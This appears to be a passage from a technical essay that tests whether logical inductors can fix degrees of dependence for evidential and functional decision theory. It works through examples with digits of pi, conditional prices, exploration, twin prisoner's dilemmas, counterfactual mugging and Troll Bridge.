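Garrabrant and colleagues do not apply their theorems to degrees of dependence. The following example is not theirs, but it relies only on their results and an assumption about the digits of pi.

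An agent runs program A and the other player runs program B, both on the same number n. A finds the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) and returns 1 ("cooperate") if it is odd and 0 ("defect") if it is even. B finds the same digit and the next one, and returns the same answer as A unless the next digit is 0, in which case it returns the opposite answer. The agent knows both programs and n, but she cannot calculate the digits before she has to choose.

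Suppose that the two digits are jointly unpredictable. This means that each of the hundred possible pairs, from 00 to 99, has a frequency of 1 in 100 under every allowed weighting. The first digit is odd in 50 of the pairs, and in 45 of those the second digit is not 0. Counting the other cases in the same way gives the price that each combination of outputs approaches:

| | B returns 1 | B returns 0 |
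|---|---|---|
| **A returns 1** | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| **A returns 0** | $0.05 | $0.45 |

By the theorem on pseudorandom sequences, the price of "A returns 1" tends to 50 cents and the price of "both return 1" tends to 45 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues define a conditional probability in the usual way, by dividing the price of the two claims together by the price of the condition. (They cap the result at 1, because early prices can be badly incoherent. If "X and Y" cost 12 cents while Y cost 1 cent, the probability of X given Y would otherwise be 1,200%.) Here the division gives

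q_C → 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9,

q_D → 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1,

and so

q_C − q_D → 0.8.

On any particular day the figures will be slightly off. For instance, the market might price "A returns 1" at 52 cents, "B returns 1" at 51 cents and "both return 1" at 46 cents. If its prices are consistent, "A returns 0 and B returns 1" costs 5 cents and "A returns 0" costs 48 cents. Then q_C is about 0.885, q_D is about 0.104 and the degree is about 0.78. As n grows, the error shrinks towards zero.

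Changing B changes the degree predictably. If B returns the opposite answer whenever the next digit is 0 or 1, the programs match 80% of the time and the degree tends to 0.6. The agent with the untraced subroutine also arrived at 0.6, and she would be right to use it if her pair of programs came from a series like this one. If B returns the opposite answer for five of the ten digits, the degree tends to 0, even though B still does every calculation that A does.

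Suppose that in the original example the agent keeps the probability of a match at 0.6, which coherence alone would allow and which gives a degree of 0.2. She then prices "both return 1" at 30 cents, although such claims are true 45% of the time. A trader can buy them at an average profit of 15 cents a share, and can make the same profit by selling "A returns 1 and B returns 0", which she prices at 20 cents although such claims are true only 5% of the time. The mistake could also lead her to defect when she should cooperate, if the stakes are such that cooperating requires a degree above 0.4.

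### What the 0.8 measures

For any single n, the market's uncertainty is temporary. Once the prover has reached both digits, the price of "A and B return the same answer" goes to $0 or $1. (One of the two conditional probabilities is then conditional on an output that A does not have, which raises a separate problem about actions an agent does not take.) An agent who knew all logic would never have priced a match at 90 cents. In this sense the 0.8 reflects ignorance, as in the argument from omniscience.

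This ignorance is constrained, though. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n comes to equal the price it expects to have later. So a price of 90 cents in effect gives a 90% chance that the price will end at $1 and a 10% chance that it will end at $0. The agent expects her estimate to change, but she can't say in advance whether it is too high or too low.

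A different logical inductor could list the traders in another order or start from other prices. If the digits are pseudorandom relative to its market as well, its prices approach the same values and its degree also tends to 0.8. In the method that built a theory from random programs, by contrast, switching to another universal machine could reverse the odds of a match, and nothing corrected them until the programs had run. In a logical inductor, a trader can learn from earlier pairs and profit from wrong odds on a given pair long before the prover reaches it.

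The figure matches a frequency across many values of n. The agent who runs A uses this frequency because no efficient method distinguishes her case from the others. She already knows her input and has nothing more to observe, so the figure does not come from doubt about n.

Conditional prices give EDT's degree of dependence. FDT's degree depends on what B would return if A's function had a different output, and the market has no price for that. In this example, however, B's program contains the calculation of A's answer. An FDT agent can suppose that this answer is different, keep the next digit fixed and follow the rest of B's program. B then does the same as A unless the next digit is 0, in which case it does the opposite. The market gives these two cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the degree is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as EDT's. The two theories agree here because the next digit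 gives no information about the first digit.

### Unpredictable to whom?

The digits of pi are as fixed as the sum of 1 and 1, so they can be unpredictable only relative to some method of prediction. Under the definition, a sequence is pseudorandom if it is unpredictable to every efficient rule that can use the market's prices. Changing what these rules can do would change which sequences count as pseudorandom, and might change the degree of dependence.

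Suppose a trader finds a quick test that flags half of all values of n. The next digit is 0 for one in five flagged values and for none of the others. The overall frequency of 0 is still one in ten, but the sequence of matches is no longer pseudorandom, because the test picks out a part with fewer matches. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general theorem for sequences whose frequency varies in a way that an efficient rule can follow. If the digits are otherwise unpredictable, the degree tends to 0.6 for flagged values and to 1 for the rest. The average over all pairs is still 0.8, but that is no longer the right figure for any pair. If a quick test identified every 0, the degree would tend to 1 or −1 for each pair.

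The definition also has to mention the market's own prices, because the trader in the proof uses them to decide when to buy. Suppose B checks the market on day n and returns the same answer as A only if the price of "A and B return the same answer" is below 80 cents. (A standard construction in logic lets a program refer to itself in this way.) Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of such a sentence tends to 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, traders would know that the programs match and would buy; if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on, since smooth orders can't respond to arbitrarily small differences in price. If A's answer remains unpredictable, the degree tends to 0.6. Yet anyone with enough time to compute the day's price exactly can tell whether the programs match.

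Garrabrant and colleagues assume throughout, without trying to prove it, that no allowed rule can predict the remote digits of pi. They note that if coin tosses with probability p of heads decided which sentences were true, the resulting sequence would almost surely be pseudorandom with frequency p. This shows that the definition fits real randomness, but the outputs of two fixed programs do not come from coin tosses. The degree of 0.8 is therefore conditional on a mathematical claim about what efficient methods can achieve, and the agent can be wrong about that claim.

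Sometimes a frequency never settles, even though nobody can predict the individual cases. Suppose the pairs come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and B uses a single remote digit for each block to decide whether to match A. If the digit is 0, none of the block's pairs match; otherwise they all do. The latest block makes up about nine-tenths of all the pairs so far, so the overall proportion of matches keeps swinging, and the original definition of pseudorandomness does not apply.

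Garrabrant and colleagues consider a similar sequence, in which the parity of one remote digit decides each block. They count only weightings that put a limited amount of weight on any stretch of days during which results are still outstanding, so a large block can't dominate the average just because it is large. By this standard their sequence has a frequency of one half, and they prove that its prices tend to 50 cents. Similarly, if the digits for the blocks and for A's answers are unpredictable, the price of a match tends to 90 cents and the degree to 0.8. An agent who instead relied on the proportion of matches so far would change her figure drastically after every block whose digit was 0.

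The guarantees are weaker for sequences that are not pseudorandom even in this broader sense and that follow no pattern an efficient rule can state. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, under any allowed weighting, the average gap between price and truth repeatedly returns close to zero, and that it converges to zero if it converges at all. This constrains the average over many pairs of programs but doesn't fix the price for each pair, so it doesn't give each pair a definite degree of dependence.

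## How far do the degrees depend on the starting point, the computing limit and the moment?

Programs A and B return the same answer unless a certain remote digit of pi is 0, and their degree of dependence tends to 0.8. The market's prices approach this limit as the day number n grows, but an agent has to choose on a particular day, and logical induction requires very little of the prices on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, someone ruins a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day, for instance by setting them all to 0. The market is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one bad day, and exploitation requires unlimited profit.

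Someone could just as well tamper with the degree. Suppose that on day 23 each program has an even chance of returning 1, but the price of "both return 1" is 0. Then q_C is 0, q_D is 1 and the degree is −1. The same could happen on each of the first billion days without breaking the rule.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm produces one definite set of prices each day, but only after someone has chosen the order in which to list the traders and the order in which to try candidate prices. The theory leaves both choices open.

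### No deadline for learning

Garrabrant and colleagues say a logical inductor learns prices "in a timely manner". They define this to mean that for any margin of error, there is a day after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin. The definition doesn't limit how late that day can be. The degree for A and B might settle within 0.01 of 0.8 by day 100, or not until day 10^100.

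No single deadline could hold for all logical inductors. For any proposed deadline, one can take an inductor that meets it and spoil its prices on the following day.

Even for one inductor, no program can calculate a deadline for every sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. One could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side:

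1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a price that is still outside some margin after the day that the program names for it.

If the sentence is provable, the first search ends. If it is not, the second search ends, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every unprovable sentence settles at a value below $1. A computer could therefore determine whether any sentence of arithmetic is provable, which is known to be impossible.

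This argument rules out a method that works for every sentence, but it doesn't rule out a bound on one inductor's prices for a narrower class, such as claims about programs that are certain to halt. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute its prices and how many days those prices take to converge, but they leave the details as an open problem.

### Who starts with the money

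Before the prices converge, they depend on which traders have the most money. Suppose that two traders bet on whether A and B match. One values a match at 90 cents and the other at 50 cents, and each orders shares in proportion to the gap between its own value and the price, p. If the first trader's orders are three times as sensitive to this gap, the market balances when

3 × (0.90 − p) + 1 × (0.50 − p) = 0,

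which gives a price of 80 cents. If the second trader's orders are three times as sensitive instead, the price is 60 cents. When each program has an even chance of returning 1, these prices give degrees of 0.6 and 0.2. With $400,000 for mutual defection, where cooperating requires a degree above 0.4, an agent should cooperate in the first market and defect in the second.

The difference should eventually disappear. If the pairs match 90% of the time, the second trader in the 60-cent market sells 0.3 of a share per pair and loses 30 cents a share on average, or 9 cents per pair. A budget of $9 would run out after about a hundred pairs. But the trader loses money only when the theorem prover settles a pair, and settling a hundred pairs could take an extremely long time for very remote digits of pi.

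In the algorithm, a trader's influence depends on its place in the list. The first trader's copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/4, and the hundredth trader's has a weight of 2^−101. The hundredth trader would have to double the size of its trades 99 times to have as much influence as the first. It also cannot trade before day 100. If only that trader trades on how often the programs match, the early prices will not reflect that frequency.

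A bad start can have permanent effects. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and never loses it, because its mistaken bets are conditional on an action that the agent never takes and so are never settled.

### A frequency that never settles

Convergence doesn't guarantee that an agent's record will look good either. When the pairs come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single remote digit decides each block, the price of a match tends to 90 cents. If the tenth block's digit is 0, the agent gives a 90% chance to a billion false claims in a row. The proportion of matches so far falls to about 10% or less, and the next block of matches raises it back above 90%.

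Garrabrant and colleagues show that a good reasoner will often look badly calibrated on their own version of this sequence, called "clusters". A reasoner is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims that she thinks 90% likely are true. A logical inductor meets this standard only in a weak sense. As it prices more and more claims between 89 and 91 cents, the proportion of them that are true may settle, in which case it settles within that range. Otherwise, the proportion is guaranteed only to keep returning to the range or arbitrarily close to it.

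The nth claim has 2^(n−1) possible histories of earlier results. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if each price were judged in light of those results, small errors across so many cases would make the answer useless.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a better guarantee for an agent who leaves enough time between the claims she scores. If she scores one pair and waits until a fast program could have worked out the result before scoring another, the average error tends to zero. In the block example she would have to skip almost every pair, since the digits take far longer to calculate than the blocks take to pass.

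A degree of 0.8 may therefore be right for each pair but a poor guide to a long run of decisions. If the agent's next billion decisions all fall within one block, the programs will agree in all of them or in none.

### One pair, many series

The guarantees concern endless series, but an agent usually wants to know about one pair of programs, and that pair belongs to many series. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that a certain program returns 17 on input 32, which belongs both to the series of claims that the program returns 17 on input n and to the series of claims that it returns n on input 32. Philosophers of probability face the same difficulty when they ask for the probability that one person will die within a year, because that person belongs to many groups with different death rates.

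Suppose the agent and the other player each run a program on input 5,000. The two programs give the same output on 90% of all inputs, but on only 75% of multiples of 1,000. The overall rate gives a degree of dependence of 0.8, while the rate for multiples of 1,000 gives 0.5 if each program still has an even chance of cooperating.

Trading moves prices towards the rate for the narrower group. If a share in any match costs 90 cents, a trader can sell shares only for multiples of 1,000 and make an average profit of 15 cents a share. Its sales push the price for those inputs down towards 75 cents. A trader that knows only the overall rate will then buy these shares because they look cheap, but at 75 cents it makes nothing on average, so it cannot push the price back up for long.

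But the digits of 5,000 also add up to 5, and the programs might match on 95% of numbers with that property. Infinitely many multiples of 1,000 have it too, including 14,000 and 23,000, so traders can also learn the rate for the combination. One can keep adding properties until only 5,000 is left, where the rate is either 0% or 100% and the agent doesn't know which. In practice, the price will reflect the narrowest groups in which traders have already seen enough results to make money.

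None of this determines the price of a pair that resembles no earlier one. Adding one such pair to a series of familiar ones doesn't change the series' long-run frequency, so a theorem about that frequency doesn't constrain the new pair's price. Some traders may still bet on it because of rough features, such as how many lines the two programs share, but they made their money on other pairs and have never risked it on a pair like this.

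The forum post *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* has the same problem with whole decisions. It proposes an agent that treats each decision as one of an endless series and follows the strategy with the best average result so far. Its main example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor called Omega looks at a digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

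An agent who always pays gains $4,950 per digit on average if the series includes all the digits, half of which are even, but loses $100 every time if it includes only the even ones. The recommended action therefore depends on the series, even though an agent whom Omega asks for $100 is in the same situation in both. The post compares choosing a series to choosing a prior, the probabilities with which a reasoner begins. It suggests using the broader series unless there is a reason not to, and describes a universal one as unlikely to be found.

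The traders do the opposite of what that advice recommends. A trader makes money by predicting this case as accurately as possible, so it uses the narrowest group it can. The agent in counterfactual mugging, however, does best on average by following a strategy that ignores which digit came up.

### What counts as too hard to compute

A degree of 0.8 also depends on the limit on what traders can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. They note that the method would work just as well with linear-time traders, whose running time grows only in proportion to n. The resulting inductor would, however, lack some desirable properties.

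Take the test that flags half of all inputs, including every one on which A and B differ, and suppose that it takes about n² steps. Suppose also that a second test, taking about 2^n steps, shows for each input whether they match, and that no faster test helps. If the market's own prices do not give away either test's results, the degree depends on the traders as follows:

| Time allowed to traders | Test they can use | Degree on flagged inputs | Degree on other inputs |
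|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Polynomial | The first | 0.6 | 1 |
| Exponential | Both | 1 or −1 | 1 |

The programs are the same in each row. If cooperating requires a degree above 0.7, an agent that relies on the linear-time market will cooperate on every flagged input, while one that relies on the polynomial-time market will defect on all of them.

### The day on which the agent reads the price

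Even with a fixed class of traders, the degree for a given pair changes as the market learns more. Suppose that A and B both in fact return 1 on some input. The following table shows EDT's degree for that pair after different discoveries:

| What the market has learned | q_C | q_D | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how often such pairs match | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A and B match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B returns 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
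| A returns 1 | 0.9 | no value | no value |

Any of these true discoveries might come first, so the degree can rise to 1 or fall to 0 depending on the order in which the prover finds its theorems. Once both outputs are settled in the market, it no longer gives a degree, so an agent who wants to use a partial degree must read it before then.

### Going back to an earlier stage

An agent who already knows the relevant logical facts might still consult her earlier beliefs about them. The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* considers this as a way to construct the graph of dependences that functional decision theory needs. One can look for dependence between logical facts in their joint probabilities only while the facts are still uncertain, so the post suggests using a logical inductor's probabilities from an earlier day, when it was still uncertain about them.

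Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy from a standpoint that ignores some of the logical facts the agent has since learned. For ordinary facts, an updateless agent can return to her prior and choose the policy that looked best before she observed anything. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor's beliefs have no such prior behind them. Another attempt used universal inductors, which have no theorems until someone supplies them. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that these are uncertain about which logical theory is true, whereas the agent needs to be uncertain about what particular computations return.

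*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that removing a single fact and keeping the rest has no clean meaning for an inductor. Some traders calculate digits of pi by familiar methods, others by methods nobody has invented yet, and others by encrypted programs or programs that check themselves for errors. To make them all accept a false digit, one would have to change more and more of mathematics. If one alters only the obvious calculations, the result depends on which traders have the most money, so one inductor might accept the false digit while another still works out the true one.

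The forum post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* therefore has the agent choose using a whole earlier state of the inductor. An agent facing problem n first runs the inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning the information available at the later stage n into an action. In counterfactual mugging, if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n), the policy of paying looks profitable, so the agent chooses it and pays $100 even though she knows by stage n that the digit is even.

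The post calls this method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. If f grows quickly, the agent may already know the digit at the early stage. If f grows slowly, she ignores more of her knowledge, but her policies take longer to become sensible. The post concludes that one can view a decision from many levels of processing power and that nothing singles out one of them as correct.

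A commenter asks whether the agent could use a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Another replies that adding stages gives more protection against knowing too much but also leads to more silly decisions from the earliest stage, and that no general solution exists. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* mentions that the agent could also use the early stage to decide how long to wait. The choice of stage would then depend on the early stage's own prices, which may be the least reliable of all.

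*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* suggests giving the earlier self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. It seems right to pay Omega over the trillionth digit of pi but silly to pay over the third, which most people already know. The position of the trillionth digit takes only about 12 digits to write down, so the earlier self has far too little time to calculate the answer. But she does have time to notice that 206,892,346 is even, so she would refuse to pay if Omega's bet were about that.

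The rule allows for the time anyone needs just to understand a question, but it also makes the answer depend on notation. If Omega writes the position as a sum of a billion 1s, the earlier self gets enough time to calculate the billionth digit, and she keeps her money. The post accepts this result. It is awkward for degrees of dependence, because the same two programs on the same input could have a degree of 0.8 or 1 depending on how someone writes the input.

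The choice of stage matters much less for some pairs than for others. With very remote digits of pi, the price of a match may settle near 90 cents long before the prover reaches the digits, and any stage in between gives a degree of about 0.8. With the third digit of pi there is no such interval, because prices reflect the digit itself before they reflect any frequencies. For pairs between these extremes, some traders find the answer while others are still learning how often such pairs match, so each stage may give a different degree.

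### Relative or arbitrary?

A defender of partial degrees can accept this dependence and still deny that the degrees are arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but its speed relative to the road has one correct value. Similarly, the degree of dependence between A and B might be 0.8 relative to polynomial-time traders and different relative to exponential-time traders, and both values could be correct.

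This is a good reply for an endless series of pairs, because the degree tends to 0.8 regardless of how the traders started, as long as they cannot predict the digits.

The comparison with a car's speed is a weaker reply for one pair on one day. A car has only one speed relative to a given road. But specifying polynomial-time traders and day 23 doesn't settle the degree, because a logical inductor may have any prices on day 23. Also specifying the prover, the list of traders, their weights and the method of searching for prices would give the degree a single value. But a person's hunch also has a single value relative to that person, and this doesn't show that the hunch is reasonable.

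The defender may answer that an agent doesn't choose her computing limit, since she has a certain machine and a certain number of hours. That does make the limit a fact about her, but a limit such as polynomial time restricts only how running time grows over an endless series. For any single pair, there is a fast trader with the right answer written into its code and another with the wrong one, and both belong to the linear-time class as well as the polynomial-time class. Each trader's effect on the price depends on its weight, which comes from the order in which someone listed the traders.

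An agent who goes back to an earlier stage cannot use her actual computing limit to choose which one, because she is deliberately using less computation than she has. She could ask which policy she would have wanted before she knew the answer, but more than one stage fits that description, and she might have wanted to cooperate at some of them and not at others.

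## What fixes the degree for an action the agent does not take?

Programs A and B had a definite degree of dependence in the limit because nobody could predict A's output, so traders kept winning and losing money on both conditional probabilities. A deciding agent is usually much easier to predict. If she defects in every round, traders learn this from her record and the price of "the agent cooperates" falls towards zero, but the degree still requires a value for q_C.

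### Dividing by a vanishing price

q_C is the price of "both cooperate" divided by the price of "the agent cooperates". If the price of "the agent cooperates" is 50 cents, as it was for A, an error of 0.01 cents in the price of "both cooperate" changes q_C by only 0.0002. If it is 0.01 cents, the same error changes q_C by 1. Logical induction requires both prices to tend to zero, but this requirement doesn't determine their ratio.

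The problem remains even with an exact copy of the agent. The price of "the agent cooperates and her copy defects" goes to zero, but this forces q_C to 1 only if the price of "the agent cooperates" stays well above zero.

If the probability of an action is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues define any probability conditional on that action as 1. They call this nonstandard but convenient, and suggest it could be justified by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if the probability that the agent cooperates is zero, then conditional on the agent cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability 1 and also defects with probability 1.

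Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the prices of a logical inductor for some theory are conditioned on a sentence X, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with X added as an axiom. For example, conditioning an inductor for pure logic on the axioms of arithmetic gives an inductor for arithmetic. Everything they prove about patterns and frequencies therefore applies to the conditional prices too.

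However, this guarantee is trivial for an action that the agent does not take. If the program returns "defect", arithmetic refutes "this program returns cooperate", so adding that sentence as an axiom produces a contradictory theory. Once the prover finds the contradiction, no consistent world remains in which a trader's shares could be worth anything. No trader can exploit the market after that, so any prices pass the test.

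Garrabrant and colleagues note that in 1993, a mathematician could have said what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, for instance that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem was proved in 1994, logic alone gives the answer that 1 = 2. The earlier answer seems more sensible, and there is some reason to expect a logical inductor to give it, because the inductor's beliefs must allow for the theorem being false until the prover rules that out. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that those beliefs are reasonable.

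### Bets that never get settled

The problem can arise in a very easy decision. In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 and wants as much money as possible. She uses a logical inductor to estimate how much she will get given each choice, and takes the one with the higher estimate. With at least one logical inductor, she takes the $5 every time.

In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts. A contract on "Y if X" pays $1 if X and Y are both true and nothing if X is true and Y is false. If X is false, the trader gets its money back. (At a price of 30 cents, a trader can build this contract from one share of "X and Y" and 0.3 of a share of "not X".) The rich trader bets correctly on what taking the $5 will bring, but it also bets wrongly that taking the $10 would bring less than $5. Since the agent takes the $5, the trader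 gets back the money it bet on the $10 and can make the same bets in the next round. No other trader has enough money to change the prices much.

A trader like this could also keep an agent defecting against her exact copy. It would bet that the copy defects if she cooperates, which puts q_C near 0. She would then defect, and the trader would get its money back. Excessive optimism about cooperating would not last, because the agent would cooperate and the trader would lose its bet. The errors that persist therefore make an untaken action look worse than it is.

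A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggests adding traders at each decision, with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Another commenter replies that this would not hurt the rich trader, because it loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, not if the market merely gives that action some probability. A third points out that the agent can solve this example with proofs, since the payoff of each action is easy to prove. The problem is harder when the agent can't find such proofs and has to generalise from experience.

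### Exploring on purpose

Exploration makes the agent take each action now and then, so that traders have to settle their bets on it. A deterministic agent can explore by using a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below a small threshold, such as 1 cent. Whenever the sentence is true, she takes an action she would otherwise avoid.

The price tends to the threshold, as it did for the sentence about an 80-cent price. Garrabrant's agent therefore explores in about 1% of rounds, and neither her inductor nor any efficient trader can predict which ones. With exploration, she learns to take the $10 almost every time.

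One drawback is that an agent who makes many decisions may eventually explore a disastrous action. Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. An exploring agent can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule tells her to, and the two cases may have different consequences. In particular, other agents may be able to predict one but not the other. *Predictable Exploration* explains that ordinary exploration shows an agent what happens if she takes an action unpredictably, but she may need to know what happens if she takes it predictably.

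### Copies that explore separately

Suppose an agent and her copy play the twin dilemma 10,000 times, choosing afresh each time. Both normally defect, but each explores by cooperating in 1% of rounds. They explore independently, perhaps because each uses a different self-referential sentence.

The agent cooperates about 100 times. Her copy is also exploring in about one of those rounds, so q_C is about 0.01. She defects about 9,900 times, and her copy cooperates in about 99 of those rounds, so q_D is also 0.01. The degree of dependence is therefore 0, even though the two always make the same choice when neither is exploring.

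With the original payoffs, cooperating is worth $10,000 on these figures and defecting $11,000, so she keeps defecting. Starting out cooperative would not have helped her. If both normally cooperated and explored by defecting, q_C and q_D would both be 0.99, so defecting would again look $1,000 better and both would learn to defect.

Exploration has the same effect here as the independent hardware faults that lowered EDT's degree. The market's prices have come to reflect that the copies normally defect, so if the agent cooperates, they imply that she is exploring, which is no evidence about what her copy does.

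The result changes if the copies explore in the same rounds:

| Of the agent's 100 exploration rounds, the copy also explores in | q_C | q_D | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the two agents always explore together, cooperating earns $1,000,000 each time and defecting earns $1,000, so both learn to cooperate. The programs that make the normal choice are the same in all three rows. How often the exploration rounds coincide sets the degree, and a designer can choose this frequency without changing anything else about the agents.

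Garrabrant describes the same failure for an evidential agent whose opponent is about as powerful as she is and tries to imitate her. If she starts out cooperating, her exploratory defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they pay off and she learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too, but she treats its predictions as independent of her action.

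*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* shows more generally that players using logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria, with some complications, for instance when one player is much stronger than the other. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of play, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, in which no player could gain by deviating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better if the other player's action stays fixed, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

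Something similar may happen when developers train language models by reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports on Kimi K2.6, which was trained in games resembling the twin dilemma and then tested on 130 questions about decision theory. After training, 24 of its answers had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. The arithmetic above would predict this shift if the copies' choices varied independently during training. But the test measures the model's opinions about decision theory, not its estimate of how closely its copies' choices follow its own.

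### What exploration treats as an effect

Abram Demski has proposed a "law of logical causality" that describes what agents learn from exploring. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of her action if conditioning on the event changes the probability she assigns to that action.

The law explains the results for the copies. If the agent and her copy explore independently, learning that the copy cooperated leaves the agent's probability of cooperating at 1%, so she doesn't treat the copy's choice as an effect of hers. If they explore together, learning this raises her probability to 100%, so she does treat it as one.

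Under the law, a predictor's knowledge also matters. Suppose Garrabrant's agent again chooses between $5 and $10, but also receives a bonus for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor uses the same inductor as the agent, and the bonus is $1,000 multiplied by p, the market's price today for "the agent takes the $5". Taking the $5 is then worth 5 + 1,000p and taking the $10 is worth 10 + 1,000p. Because p is the same in both cases, she learns to take the $10 and loses nearly all of the bonus. If the predictor could also foresee her exploration, she would learn something new about her own action from its forecast. She would then treat the forecast as an effect of that action and learn to take the $5.

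This seems reasonable for predictors, but it goes wrong in the blackmail case. Once the homeowner has the letter, learning whether there are termites tells her what she will do, so under the law the termites count as an effect of her choice. Exploration leads her to the same conclusion, because when she gets a letter, the house is free of termites whenever she pays and has them whenever she refuses. She therefore learns to pay, although FDT recommends refusing. Exploration can thus find full dependence between her choice and the termites, where FDT finds none. The two can also disagree about the copies, where FDT finds full dependence and exploration finds none.

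### Choices in a situation that did not arise

Exploration also can't teach an agent about actions that matter only in circumstances other than her own. In Garrabrant's second obstacle, the agent learns a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, before choosing between $5 and $10. A predictor knows much more than she does about everything except the bit. If the bit is 1, she gets a large reward provided the predictor expects her to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

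The agent's best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. But when the bit is 0, she has nothing to gain from the prediction, and when it is 1, her present action doesn't affect what she would have done had it been 0. An agent that uses a logical inductor learns to take the $10 in both cases.

Garrabrant compares this with keeping secrets. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. An agent that chose its whole policy before learning the bit would get the reward, but this again requires a prior standpoint that a logical inductor doesn't have.

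### Letting others see the exploration coming

The trouble with copies and predictors comes from exploration that they can't foresee, so the agent might explore by a simple pseudorandom rule that anyone can calculate. But *Predictable Exploration* points out that her own inductor could then calculate it too. Before choosing, she would know which action she was about to take, and the other action would again have a probability near zero.

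Early exploration is meant to separate these two points in time. The agent uses an early stage of her inductor to decide whether to explore, so that a predictor with more computing power can tell when she will. In the twin dilemma, two copies that consulted the same early prices would explore in the same rounds. The early stage can't predict the exploration, so its conditional prices are well defined and would give a degree of 1. According to *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, this is not enough, because by the time the agent chooses, later stages of the inductor can determine whether she is exploring, so the untaken action again has negligible probability.

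The post proposes a test for any method that claims to solve this. In each round, the agent must state what she expects from every available action:

1. She receives a prior that correctly describes how she tends to behave, and an observation that may reveal whether she will explore this time.
2. She gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each action.
3. Usually the environment carries out the action with the highest expected utility on her own figures. Occasionally it carries out an exploratory one instead.
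4. It scores her on the utility she gets and on the accuracy of her distribution for the action that was carried out.

An agent who ignores the observation does reasonably well, because exploration keeps every action possible under the prior, but she loses whatever else she could have learned from it. An agent who uses the observation in the ordinary way may give some actions probability zero, and then she can't calculate what to expect from them. The post leaves open what a better agent would do.

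Its commenters disagree about whether an agent should need to explore. One calls exploration a hack and would prefer a theory based on the uncertainty an agent naturally has because she hasn't finished thinking. Another replies that gambling algorithms explore to avoid underestimating an option. The first answers that it makes sense to explore now to gain information for later rounds, but not to explore in a single decision just to make the probabilities well defined. The example of the copies supports this objection, because what their exploration rounds show depends on how the designer arranged them.

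### Giving traders the action as an input

Benson-Tilsen proposes a different repair in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. Each trader takes a possible action as an input and places its orders accordingly. The market then produces a separate set of prices for each action, and the agent compares them. Calculating these prices doesn't require dividing by the action's probability, so they can be calculated even when that probability is zero.

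The traders still win or lose money only on the orders they place when given the actual action. Suppose the agent always defects. A trader can make excellent predictions when its input is "defect" and predict disaster whenever its input is "cooperate", and it will never lose money on the disaster predictions. Benson-Tilsen expects the method to suffer from such spurious predictions and offers it only as a baseline.

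### Keeping counterfactuals apart from conditionals

In 2021, Demski argued in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that what an agent expects from an action should equal what she expects conditional on taking it. Otherwise, according to Demski, a bookie could get her to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. This argument supports EDT's figure for the degree. But Demski does not want the agent to calculate her expectations from the conditional probabilities, because of the Troll Bridge problem.

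In one version, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. But if the agent crosses only because her exploration rule tells her to, a troll will blow up the bridge, making crossing worth −10. She reasons that if she could prove that crossing leads to −10, she would rate it below staying and cross only when exploring, so the troll would blow up the bridge. She has therefore shown that if the claim "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong theory that proves this about a claim also proves the claim. The agent concludes that crossing leads to −10 and stays put, even though she could have crossed safely by deciding to.

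Demski proposes letting her expectation for crossing stay high even under the supposition that she has such a proof. She might then cross for a good reason within the supposition, so the argument fails. In situations that actually occur, experience should bring her expectations into line with the conditional ones.

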